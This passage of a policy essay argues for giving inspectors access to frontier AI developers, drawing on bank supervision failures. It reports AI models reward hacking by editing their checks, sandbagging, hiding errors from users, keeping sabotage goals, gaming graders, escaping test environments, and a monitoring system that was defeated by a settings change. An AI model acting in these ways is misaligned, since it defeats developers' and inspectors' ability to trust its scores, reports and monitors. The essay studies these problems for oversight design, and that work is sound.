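Examiners had a legal right to see that figure, but to ask for it they would have had to know that the portfolio existed and that the bank ran this measure on it. According to MLex's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the subcommittee recommended that regulators require banks to identify any internal investment portfolio with derivatives above a certain size, and to test their hedging practices periodically. The first recommendation implies that regulators couldn't count on getting such a list. A right to see everything is much less useful to an inspector who has no list of what exists, and a bank that misleads its examiners can keep them from asking the right question. On this evidence, the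 failure belongs mainly under "not supplied".

The figure alone might not have been enough. A large bank calculates many measures of risk, and some of them are wrong. This one is famous because the projected loss occurred, while alarming projections that proved wrong tend to be forgotten. An examiner who received the number along with the manager's opinion of it might reasonably have moved on. To check the projection, she would have needed the positions and assumptions behind it and a colleague who could rerun it. She could also have asked the manager what was wrong with the measure and whether anyone had checked.

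The bank's own risk manager had the figure in February but rejected it, having not understood the warning or perhaps not believed it. Inspectors who see only what managers consider credible would miss warnings like this, so they also need to see the rejected ones and the reasons for rejecting them.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, although its supervisors had found some of its weaknesses. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, blamed the bank's leaders first, for failing to manage basic interest rate and liquidity risk. The bank had a highly concentrated business and relied heavily on deposits above the insurance limit, whose owners have a strong reason to withdraw them at the first sign of trouble.

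An example shows why the records needed interpretation. Suppose a bank pays $100 for a ten-year bond with interest of 1.5 percent a year, and market rates then rise to 4 percent. Buyers can now get a better return elsewhere, so the bond is worth only about $80. If the bank plans to hold it until repayment, accounting rules generally let it leave the $20 loss out of its earnings. The loss does no harm as long as depositors stay. If many of them leave at once, the bank has to sell the bond and take the loss. An examiner could have complete lists of the bonds and deposits and still miss this danger, because it comes from the two in combination.

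According to the Federal Reserve's announcement, the review found that supervisors "did not fully appreciate the extent of the vulnerabilities" as the bank grew in size and complexity. It also found that when supervisors did identify vulnerabilities, they didn't take sufficient steps in response. Semafor's *Fed says it shares blame for Silicon Valley Bank’s collapse* described them as too slow to act once the problems became clear.

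Both failures can occur at the same bank. Supervisors may recognise a weakness in its controls but underestimate how much money is at stake, and so give the bank plenty of time to correct it. This is normal in bank supervision, where a correction often takes more than a year, but depositors can withdraw their money within days.

The review also blamed a change in supervisory policy, which it said had lowered standards, increased complexity and encouraged "a less assertive supervisory approach", as Baker City Herald's *Federal Reserve Takes the Blame for Silicon Valley Bank Failure* (2023) reports. This part calls for some caution because Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision at the time, led the review and used it to argue for stronger supervision. The admission that his own staff had seen problems and done too little is more convincing, because it embarrassed the Federal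 Reserve.

More documents would have done little to prevent that last failure. Supervisors already knew enough to demand more from the bank, but they also needed the power to do so and the willingness to use it.

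## The argument for standing access

After Silicon Valley Bank, nobody can claim that access is enough to prevent a disaster. Those who want it at AI developers make a more modest claim, that officials are unlikely to prevent one without it. Their argument has five premises:

1. Serious risk can arise before a model's release.
2. The company holds the evidence of that risk.
3. The risk can change faster than scheduled reviews can follow.
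4. A company can shape what it files.
5. Few companies build frontier models, and the possible harm is great enough to justify close attention to each.

The conclusion is that an inspector acting for the public should have standing access, open at all times, and be free to choose what to look at.

If risk arises before release and the evidence stays inside the company, somebody has to look inside. Access has to be standing because the risk changes quickly, whereas a yearly audit would be enough for a slow-moving risk. Inspectors also have to be able to choose what they examine, because companies can shape their filings. If filings were always complete and candid, a well-designed form would be enough. This kind of access is affordable because there are few companies to inspect. But none of these premises implies that the inspector must be an official or have a desk at the company, and the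 main proposals differ on both points.

The argument has grown more demanding over time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) warned that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly, but it asked for registration and reporting to keep regulators informed. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or their uses. This approach fits the premise about evidence, though a government can regulate a company without placing inspectors inside it.

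### Four proposals

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills would use supervision only where no other kind of regulation can achieve the goal, where the goal outweighs the risks of giving officials discretion, and where supervision could work. He thinks frontier AI meets these conditions, mainly because fixed rules would soon be out of date. Supervisors could also learn about capabilities that a developer hasn't announced and see how it uses AI in its own work. At first they might only spread good safety practices among developers, but in extreme cases they could revoke a licence. The first condition is the hardest to establish, because mandatory reports on frontier AI are too new for anyone to know how well they work.

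Michael Bennett, in an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that supervision should be continuous and dedicated. A team should get to know one company well, receiving information often and making unscheduled inquiries in between. He lists five features shared by banking and nuclear power that could explain why they have such supervision: firms can game predictable reports, the businesses are complex, conditions can worsen quickly, accidents are very costly and there are few firms to watch. Frontier AI shares these features, with three to six American companies by his count. Bennett admits that politics may also help explain these regimes, so the resemblance is only suggestive.

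Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a policy group, describes a resident team in a fictional account of a company named Unicorn AI. Ten to twelve federal examiners work there on a standing basis, and the company can't refuse them. They see internal evaluation results, red-team reports, threshold assessments and records of who escalated what to whom. They stay out of product decisions and act as "guests, not overseers". Because they are there every day, they know what is normal, so when an evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the head of the team asks why. A separate federal team tests each new model before the company uses it internally and again before release, but training isn't subject to a test.

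ARI's formal proposal, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, is less definite. It includes a dedicated oversight team modelled on the Federal Reserve's, but doesn't specify the team's size or where the examiners would work. Its main mechanism is scheduled review, with extra examinations after an incident report or a whistleblower's disclosure. The proposal therefore relies less on the speed of change than ARI's story does. The records listed in the story are also mostly the company's own reports, and they don't include transcripts, the nearest equivalent to a bank's loan files.

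Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, wants similar access for private evaluators with the government's backing. A few of them would read the company's Slack (its internal messaging system), look through logs and ask to speak to executives. He gives four reasons for not sending officials:

- The government lacks the expertise.
- Agencies are fighting over AI policy, and expertise built up in one could go to waste if another wins.
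- Evaluators already have a working relationship with the developers' safety teams.
- Placing officials inside private companies is too intrusive, and he compares it to what the Chinese Communist Party does.

His evaluators would have little power of their own. They could alert someone in government, who would then telephone the company.

| Proposal | Who looks | Where they work | Premises it leans on most |
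|---|---|---|---|
| Wills | Officials | Not fixed | Evidence inside the company, speed of change |
| Bennett | Officials | Mostly anywhere | All five |
| ARI's blueprint | Officials, perhaps joined later by accredited private verifiers | Not stated | Risk before release, companies' power to shape their claims |
| Leicht | Private evaluators backed by government | At the company | Speed of change, evidence inside the company |

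### Whether inspectors need a desk at the company

Bennett regards whether inspectors are based on site as an operational detail. Nuclear inspectors live near the machinery they watch, but financial supervisors can do almost everything remotely, and British ones generally do. He expects AI supervision to be more like financial supervision. His one exception is testing that examines a model's weights and internal computations, which he would keep at the company's offices for security.

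Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, see more value in working on site, although they are writing about private evaluators. Remote work often means sending login credentials over the internet, and anyone who stole them could take model weights or remove safety controls. A copy of the developer's systems built for outsiders to examine can soon be out of date. Evaluators on site can also question staff more easily, and employees may tell them informally about concerns they haven't raised with management.

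The security argument is strong, but Bennett already accepts it for the most sensitive work. The argument about conversation has some support from the studies of closed bank offices, though those banks also lost regular attention from nearby supervisors. Being on site doesn't guarantee access. None of the outside assessors now placed at OpenAI can read its internal Slack, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An inspector in another city who could read it would probably learn more than they do. It seems most sensible to give inspectors the right to work on site at any time. They would use it for sensitive tests and interviews, and read ordinary records wherever they like.

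### Is testing before release enough?

Testing models requires far less official discretion than inspecting developers does. Customers can't misuse a model until it is released, so the government could require only that each one be tested first.

The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against this. The break-in at Hugging Face involved an unreleased model. Anthropic then disclosed three cases in which internal models reached the internet from misconfigured test environments and got into other organisations' systems, and Meta reportedly had a similar case, as Charnock and colleagues recount. All of these incidents happened during testing, so a government test before release would have come too late. ARI's earlier test, before internal use, might also have been too late, because developers run their own evaluations first.

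But a binding standard for isolating test environments might have prevented these incidents without any inspectors. The incidents also don't show that training itself is dangerous, or that tests of a finished model miss problems that tests of a checkpoint would catch.

A company could also disclose evidence instead of bringing inspectors in. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) sets out what developers should report about the capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance of models they use internally. This would be an improvement, but a developer can only disclose what it knows. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents. Changing a single software setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so that monitoring was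 much less likely to cover it. METR found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, which Anthropic therefore couldn't have disclosed. This is good evidence for access, but weaker evidence for standing access, since a private evaluator found the vulnerabilities on a short visit.

### How much difference standing access makes

If reviewers spend one week of every quarter at a developer, a dangerous three-day evaluation held at a random time has about an 11 percent chance of overlapping with their visit (10 days in 91). Reviewers can read the logs later, but by then a model may already have broken into something. Developers also move on to new models quickly. According to Leicht, a week after GPT-6 Astra surprised its new users, OpenAI revealed that it was using an even better model internally.

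ARI wants reviews after an incident or a major change, and so does Charnock and Williams's group. Such reviews would narrow the gap, but they depend on someone noticing the incident or change, and Anthropic's incidents went undetected at first.

Standing access wouldn't raise the 11 percent to 100, because a team that is always there still has to pick the dangerous evaluation out of many and may pick the wrong ones. To have a reasonable chance of choosing correctly, it would need a list of planned evaluations showing which tools and network connections each model will get. Without that list, inspectors could be in the building all week and hear about the break-in only afterwards, much as JPMorgan's examiners couldn't ask about a portfolio they didn't know existed.

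### Could inspectors understand what they see?

AI lacks the agreed measures of risk that banks and nuclear regulators use. Bennett acknowledges this but thinks it strengthens the case for supervision, because nobody knows enough to write good fixed rules.

He is right about the rules, but officials with flexible rules still need to learn how to interpret a transcript. The Leap Blog (2026) raises a related problem with banks that use AI. Banks can't fully inspect the models they rent, and if regulators respond by demanding more documentation, banks will choose models that are easy to document over better ones. AI developers could similarly respond to inspectors by favouring tests that produce tidy reports.

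Inspectors can still find many faults without a general measure of safety. They can check whether a monitor covers the activity it should, whether a summary leaves out failed tests, and whether the company followed its safety framework when a model crossed a threshold. They do this by comparing records with each other or with what a system actually does. These comparisons don't help when all the records agree and the question is whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If a model deceives its users in one task out of 50,000, the inspector has no standard for deciding whether that should stop a release, and the company's experts will probably be more confident of their answer than she is of hers.

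Finding capable inspectors may be harder than paying them. A team of eleven at $300,000 each would cost $3.3 million a year, about 3 percent of the $100 million a developer must spend on training in a year before ARI's rules apply. But nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, according to Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* reports that the federal testing centre hired a head who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials fired him within days. Choosing another agency doesn't solve this. Lawfare points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission, one reported candidate to oversee an industry-run regulator, lacks the technical expertise and the clearance system to evaluate models for cyber risks.

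The argument also assumes that there are few companies, which may become less true. ARI's fictional company is the twelfth to come under the rules, and twelve such teams would need 120 to 144 examiners. ARI expects the number of developers to grow and doubts that the government could examine all of them continuously.

### What staff might stop writing down

Discretionary access is meant to show inspectors more than the version of events a company prepares for outsiders, but staff who expect an inspector to read their messages may write fewer of them. Leicht predicts that a Slack channel would go quiet if government experts joined it. Fear of lawsuits could have a similar effect, because an inspector's notes might end up in court. Charnock, Williams and their colleagues mention a case in which a federal court ordered Capital One to produce a consultant's report on a data breach.

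Private evaluators don't necessarily avoid the problem. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, and two of them believe it was because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). One says his former colleagues are now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes their account and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information. The public evidence doesn't settle who is right, but staff could become more cautious either way.

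This objection is weakest for technical records. Software produces transcripts and training logs automatically, and a company would find it hard to do its own work without them or its scoring code. Records in which people express doubt are more vulnerable, such as a message warning that a test looks wrong or a note explaining why a manager rejected the warning. A rejected warning of this kind was central to the London Whale case. Financial firms must keep business conversations on company systems, but as Bennett says, people can always talk privately in person. Inspectors would have to make up for part of the loss through interviews, which work only if staff can speak without fearing for their jobs.

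### False assurance

People who know that inspectors are inside a company may assume that it is safe. Bank supervision gives some reason to worry, because three large supervised banks failed in the spring of 2023. They had ranked 14th, 16th and 29th in the country a few months earlier (Tarullo 2026). Customers, other agencies and the developer's own staff may check less carefully because they think inspectors are doing it for them.

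A law can limit this effect. Under ARI's blueprint, passing an examination would give a developer no immunity and no presumption in its favour if it were sued. Inspectors could also publish a list of what they hadn't examined. But supervision depends heavily on confidentiality, because companies share more when they trust officials to keep the information private. In ARI's story, examiners and the company disagree over whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and the dispute never becomes public, so outsiders would know that inspectors were there but not what had worried them.

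Reviewing models one at a time can also miss risks that build up across the industry, as Mehta argues in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), and a team devoted to one company would be badly placed to see them. The objection shows that a team with narrow access and no power could be worse than none if its presence persuaded others to stop looking, but it doesn't show that inspectors would be useless.

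### The danger from government

Inspectors embedded in AI companies could abuse their position by favouring one developer over another or demanding changes for political reasons. Even honest inspectors could become too close to the company or lose its secrets to hackers.

This worry has a recent example. According to Hyperdimensional, written by a former staff member of the same White House, the voluntary programme under the June executive order became a licensing system in practice. The administration revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model, and OpenAI apparently released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of American companies at the government's request. Nobody, apparently including the officials who granted approval, knew what a developer had to do to get it.

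No inspectors were involved, so keeping officials out of the building doesn't prevent arbitrary decisions. Better information might make those decisions less arbitrary. The more direct remedy is to limit what officials can do with what they learn. Under ARI's blueprint, an emergency order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the whole system would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Such limits work best on formal orders, but much of a supervisor's influence is informal. A company that changes its plans after a quiet suggestion has no order to challenge in court.

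Leicht's private evaluators would put some distance between the state and the company, but the phone call from the White House that he describes is also an informal order without written criteria. He concedes that this trades one objectionable concentration of power for another.

Private evaluators also have a conflict of interest, because they sign contracts with the companies they evaluate. California legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan makes this point in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite the auditor Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud there. Leicht replies that evaluators could be tougher once the government required companies to admit them. This is plausible only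 if the company can't replace a tough evaluator with a friendlier one. ARI proposes paying private verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, capping the share of revenue that each could earn from one developer, and eventually having the government assign some of them.

Private evaluators could probably start sooner than officials because they already have capable staff. But they can stay against a company's wishes only if the government gives them that right. California could be the first to grant it. Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to advise by November 2026 on whether to require embedded evaluators at the developers of the most powerful systems.

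## Training runs in progress

A government has to decide how much access inspectors get to a model in training, whether they are officials or private evaluators. That access can range from knowing that the training run exists to experimenting on the partly trained model.

### From notice of a run to a half-trained model

An inspector needs at least to be told that a run exists, or she can't ask about it. She can check a list of runs against the company's computing records. If the company has 100,000 chips and the listed runs account for 70,000, she can ask how the company is using the other 30,000.

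The plan and the computing budget show what the run is for and how capable staff expect the model to be. An inspector can use them to estimate when the model will overtake the best existing one, though the plan covers only what staff intended. AISI, the British government's AI testing institute, suggests testing models at that point, even mid-training.

Live measures and alerts show how the run is going. They include the prediction error, the average score on each group of tasks, hardware faults, and warnings from any software that scans transcripts. An inspector might see that scores on programming tasks doubled overnight, but she couldn't tell from the curve whether the model had learned to program or to fool the scoring code.

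An inspector needs to see the reinforcement learning environments, with their instructions and scoring rules, so that she can work out before a run starts which behaviour it will reinforce, including behaviour that nobody intended. The example answers that developers train models to imitate are useful for the same reason. If somebody had trained a model to behave differently on seeing a secret phrase, the training data would probably contain the phrase, which a tester would otherwise have to guess. METR's method for investigating incidents also includes examining the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, Tom's Guide reports. But if the inspector finds a loophole in the scoring code, she can't conclude from that alone that the model found it too.

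Staff often change a run midway by repairing scoring code, adding data, or resuming from an earlier checkpoint. An inspector who sees only the current training environments may never learn that an earlier version had a fault. Records of the changes show what staff noticed and what they did about it.

Transcripts show what the model did on particular attempts, which score curves and scoring code do not. For example, during training, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its later versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

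Even a complete set of transcripts covers only the situations that came up, but an inspector who can query checkpoints can create new ones. Suppose she notices that the model seems more honest when its instructions mention a review. She can compare a checkpoint's responses to the same task, run a hundred times with that mention and a hundred times without it. She can also repeat a test on successive checkpoints to find out when a behavior began. This works only if the company has kept the checkpoints, so she would need a say in when it deletes them. She would also need an isolated system to test them on, because an unfinished model may have few safeguards.

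### How training can reward cheating

In the environment described earlier, a model repairs faulty software and scores one if every check passes. Staff might have left the checks in a file the model can edit.

1. The task is hard, so the model's honest attempts succeed only 2 percent of the time. In one attempt in 1,000, it happens to edit the checks instead, which always scores one.
2. The trick scores fifty times as much per attempt as honest work, so the training program reinforces it much more strongly.
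3. Suppose that each round of training doubles the odds of the trick, which start at 1 to 999. After ten rounds they have grown 1,024-fold, and the model edits the checks in about half its attempts.
4. The average score has risen from 2 percent to just over 50 percent, which looks like a large gain in programming skill.

Researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research and elsewhere produced this gap between score and skill in an experiment described in The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*. They trained a model to underperform on purpose, then tried to restore its abilities using reinforcement learning with a weaker model as the scorer. On Olympiad mathematics, nearly every run using reinforcement learning alone produced no real improvement, and the model instead learned to write wrong answers that convinced the scorer.

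Now suppose an engineer notices the edited checks. He locks the file, adds several thousand examples of honest repairs and continues the run. Editing the checks no longer raises the model's score, so the model stops trying it. A tester who later gives the finished model a similar task sees honest work.

After the repair, the model may have stopped cheating, or it may have learned only to leave locked files alone and still look for weak scoring elsewhere. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, makes the same point about training against deception. An assessor therefore has to find out why the bad behaviour disappeared.

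The finished model's chain of thought may not settle the question. A model usually has to work out a new trick in writing, but after many thousands of uses it may no longer need to. Developers also often penalise long reasoning, which encourages the model to omit the steps. The engineer's examples of honest repairs may also have taught it to write reasoning that sounds more innocent.

Some evidence suggests that training can give models a general interest in how they are scored. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), by Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, describes models that search for files with names like "grader.py" and reason about the grader's preferences. According to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its joint work with OpenAI showed that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning continues.

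It is harder to establish whether later training removes such a tendency or only hides it. OpenAI and Apollo tested this in a joint study, reported in The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. They gave a model a hidden goal, to sabotage a hypothetical successor, and then trained it to behave well. The sabotage stopped, but prompts designed to provoke it brought it back. The final model therefore still contained evidence of the earlier goal, which is mildly encouraging for people who test final models. But these researchers knew what to provoke because they had planted the goal themselves, while a tester who receives a finished model has to guess.

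### Apollo's case for assessing the run

Outside evaluators have mostly tested the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is insufficient:

- Some of the most severe risks may arise while the developer is using a model internally, long before release.
- Many risks depend on the company's controls and procedures as much as on the model.
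- Models can recognise a test and behave differently during it.

In the joint study with OpenAI, training against deception cut the rate of covert actions, such as lying and deliberate rule-breaking, from 13.0 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3 model. The trained models also wrote more explicitly that they were probably being tested. Covert actions rose when the researchers removed such remarks from the chain of thought and fell when they added them. Some of the improvement therefore probably came from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested. OpenAI accepts that models' awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

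Apollo Research worries most about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model can pass a final test only if it is careful enough to behave well whenever its developer could catch it, and if people can't work out from its reasoning what it would do in other situations. A model that learns to scheme during training may well be clumsy at first, so evidence could be visible for part of the run and gone by the end.

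Apollo says it is very uncertain about this. Nobody has yet seen such a model emerge outside experiments. One could also hide successfully from the start, in which case assessing the training run wouldn't help either. For many faults, such as rudeness, the training history hardly matters because a tester can check the finished model. Apollo's argument depends on scheming being hard to detect at the end of training and substantially easier to detect earlier, which is plausible but unproven. The case for inspecting training is stronger for cheating on scores, which researchers have already observed.

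Apollo proposes a training-run assessment, an in-depth analysis of everything after pretraining that leads up to a release. The assessment has three parts, which need different kinds of access.

In checkpoint tests, an assessor measures the behaviour of intermediate checkpoints without seeing any training data. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and return the transcripts, or the assessor can query the checkpoints directly and follow up on surprises. Apollo thinks developers could start with the fixed set right away. The drawback of the fixed set is that the developer sees the tests. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation of proprietary AI*, point out that evaluators also have secrets to protect, including test questions that should be kept out of training data.

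Data inspections cover the example answers, the environments and the training transcripts. Inspectors can use these to establish whether a model cheated on its actual training tasks, whether it was rewarded for cheating, and what caused it to cheat. A single broken scoring rule is fairly easy to repair, but a mild incentive to cheat across hundreds of environments is not. Apollo worries that a developer's own staff will be under pressure to conclude that their problem is the easy kind.

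A process review examines the decisions staff made during the run and what prompted each one. Suppose staff find alarming reasoning in some transcripts and train the model on examples with more benign reasoning. Doing this once is sensible, but doing it every time something alarming appears in effect trains the model to keep alarming thoughts out of its reasoning. No single decision looks wrong, so an assessor needs to see the whole series. Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how much of this training is acceptable.

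An inspector could cause the same problem. If she reports every worrying sentence in the chain of thought, and staff respond by training the model not to write such sentences, the chain of thought will gradually become less informative. She would do better to ask why a sentence appeared and check that staff corrected the cause.

Apollo expects these assessments to cause no delay, because they can take place while the run continues. The larger obstacle is that developers hesitate to open their training to assessors without a proven method, and assessors can't develop one without access. Apollo suggests starting with an old run whose secrets have lost much of their value, or with only the data between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. OpenAI has since agreed to give Apollo and METR some of this access for selected models and runs (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat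 Embeds Good Evaluators*). Apollo has an interest here because it plans to carry out such assessments. It doesn't expect regulation to make them compulsory in time. An inspector with a legal right of access wouldn't have to negotiate for it, but would still need a proven method.

### Four claims a developer should be able to support

Apollo Research wants assessors to verify or falsify specific claims rather than ask whether a model is safe in general. Its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence if it is to continue safely. They concern subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align or control it or its successors.

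1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer.
2. Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted subversion during internal deployment.
4. If the model reasoned about subversion, the developer would detect it.

An inspector would need different records to check each claim. To check the claim about incentives, she needs the environments and the training transcripts. To check the claim about the model's tendency, she needs checkpoints she can query herself. Transcripts from internal deployment would help her judge whether the model ever attempted subversion. To check the claim about detection, she needs the unedited chain of thought and the record of changes made during the run.

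The claims are more useful together than separately. A developer that trains away alarming reasoning will get better results when it tests for subversion, and someone who checked only those results would count this as progress. But the developer will also have less reason to believe that it could detect subversive reasoning.

Two of the claims are also very demanding. Flawed scoring rules are hard to avoid in a large collection of environments, so few developers could honestly say that training never rewarded cheating. They could more realistically report how often it did, how serious the cheating was and what they changed. The other claim, that a model never attempted something, would require an inspector to rule it out across an enormous number of transcripts.

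### Finding one transcript in 10,000

Suppose a model plans to deceive its developer in one of every 10,000 training transcripts. An inspector who reads 3,000 at random has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing at least one case. To raise this to 95 percent, she has to read n transcripts, where 0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9999, or about 30,000.

To have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one bad transcript, an inspector needs to read about three divided by the rate of bad transcripts, chosen at random. If she reads 3,000 random transcripts and finds no bad ones, she can be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about one in 1,000. A run with ten million transcripts could still contain about 10,000 bad ones.

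Reading 30,000 transcripts at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours. A team of eleven, the size ARI imagines, would need more than eleven weeks of full-time reading, and the training run might be over by then.

Targeted search can greatly reduce this work. Suppose the run uses 500 environments, each with 20,000 transcripts, and all 1,000 cases of deception come from one environment with a flawed scoring rule. In that environment, one transcript in 20 is deceptive, so a random sample of 60 would very probably include a case. The inspector doesn't know which environment it is, and reading 60 transcripts from each would bring her back to 30,000. But if she can use sudden jumps in the scores and weak scoring code to pick out the 20 most suspicious environments, she has to read only 1,200. This works only if the bad environment is among the 20, so she should also read some transcripts at random.

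The scoring rules, the live measures and the notes on changes save the inspector effort, because without them she would have little idea where to start.

### When a model does the reading

Inspectors have good reason to use another model, which can read all ten million transcripts. If it flags 90 percent of the 1,000 deceptive transcripts and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others, it will produce about 10,900 flags, of which 900, or about one in twelve, are correct. An inspector who reads 35 of the flagged transcripts at random then has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one deceptive transcript.

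But the model may miss the same kind of deception every time, whereas two human readers tend to miss somewhat different things. According to *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026), developers often build these monitoring systems from their own internal models. Such a monitor may share the blind spots of the model it checks. If both had picked up the same unwanted goal, the monitor might even overlook evidence deliberately, though this is more speculative. The transcripts can also contain text that misleads the monitor. Whoever writes the monitor's instructions decides what counts as suspicious, so if an inspector relies on the company's search, the company chooses which transcripts she sees.

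The inspector can check the search by planting transcripts with known deception and counting how many the model finds. This measures only how well the model detects the kinds of deception that people thought to plant, but it works better than reading the transcripts the search left out. In this example, the search missed 100 deceptive transcripts among nearly ten million, so she would have to read about 300,000 unflagged ones for a 95 percent chance of finding one.

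These problems have already arisen. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators who worked at OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach had to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved. An inspector should therefore be able to choose a model from another company to read the transcripts, write her own instructions for it and open any original transcript. The developer could still keep the model, instructions and transcripts on its own computers.

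### Should inspectors see training at all?

Not everyone who wants inspectors would have them examine training. In ARI's fictional account, training requires neither tests nor licences. The resident examiners do know about a new model months before its formal tests, and the company tells the government each quarter how much of its work on training data and algorithms it has automated. But the account never describes the examiners reading scoring rules.

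There is a good argument for this restraint. Researchers change runs constantly, and if they had to wait for an official's approval each time, the government would in effect be managing the research. A legal test is also easier to apply to a finished model than to one that changes every day. These are reasons not to give officials a veto over training, but officials can read records without one. ARI could let its resident examiners read training records without making training subject to any test or licence.

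Another objection is that training methods are too sensitive to share and would do little to help supervisors assess danger. This objection is strongest for algorithms and model design. Apollo distinguishes secrets that are valuable only in bulk, such as training data, from those that somebody could pass on in a few sentences. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy out. It can't make a person forget a short description of a better algorithm, and confidentiality agreements only partly solve that problem. But inspectors could do most of the work described above without that description. For example, they can see that a model edited its checks without knowing how the company doubled its training efficiency.

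The inspector sometimes needs to know part of the training method to interpret what she finds. For example, a developer that catches a model cheating can give the attempt a low score, which discourages the trick, or drop the attempt from training, which leaves the tendency roughly unchanged. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so she needs an engineer to explain how the company handles such attempts. He could do this in a meeting without handing over any code.

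## Internal evaluation results

Managers often see the outcome of an internal test as one number in a report. An inspector could ask for five things connected with that number:

- **The score.** She can see whether the model is above or below a threshold, which is useful only if the test measured what its name suggests.
- **The report.** This describes the test and how staff interpreted the score. She can check whether their conclusion follows from the evidence they chose to present.
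- **The transcripts behind the score.** She can check whether a success was genuine, and whether a failure came from a lack of ability, a refusal or a broken tool.
- **The tests not reported.** These include discarded runs and tests that staff planned and then dropped. She needs them to judge whether the report is a fair selection.
- **The right to run the test again.** She can find out whether the score is repeatable and how far it moves when the settings change.

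Leaving out test results can make a report misleading even if every number in it is accurate. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly at a threshold, so that half of all test rounds fall below it by chance. If staff run four rounds, they have a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of getting at least one result below the threshold, and they could report only that one. To catch this, an inspector has to compare the report with the test plan and the log of computing jobs.

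Repeating a test is a limited check on its result, because a flawed test usually gives the same flawed result twice. Bank examiners face this problem when they read validation reports on a bank's models, but they don't have to consider whether the model cheated on the test, as inspectors at AI developers would.

### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's new flagship model. It tried to measure the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

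1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to rely on estimates.
2. The model attempts each task six times.
3. Software and staff flag attempts in which the model may have cheated. Several people then check these and settle the scores.
4. METR fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent.

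The horizon therefore measures how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone. One of the measure's main authors corrected the second reading in a note for METR (2026), and also thinks many people overstate the measure's precision.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means that a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden method instead of solving the task. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden checks. In another it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

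| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated horizon | 95 percent interval | What the choice assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Not at all, by dropping those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Those attempts were otherwise like the rest |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given | Cheating shows the same ability as honest work |

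An invented example shows how one scoring decision can change the result so much. Suppose a model's odds of success halve each time task length quadruples. In 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly 45 times, cheats 35 times and fails 20 times. The horizon is the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. Under this assumption, it is 16 × (successes ÷ failures)² hours.

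- If cheating counts as failure, the horizon is 16 × (45 ÷ 55)², or about 11 hours.
- If the testers drop those attempts, it is 16 × (45 ÷ 20)², or 81 hours.
- If cheating counts as success, it is 16 × (80 ÷ 20)², or 256 hours.

METR's real curve uses tasks of many lengths, but the longest ones have a similar influence on where it crosses 50 percent.

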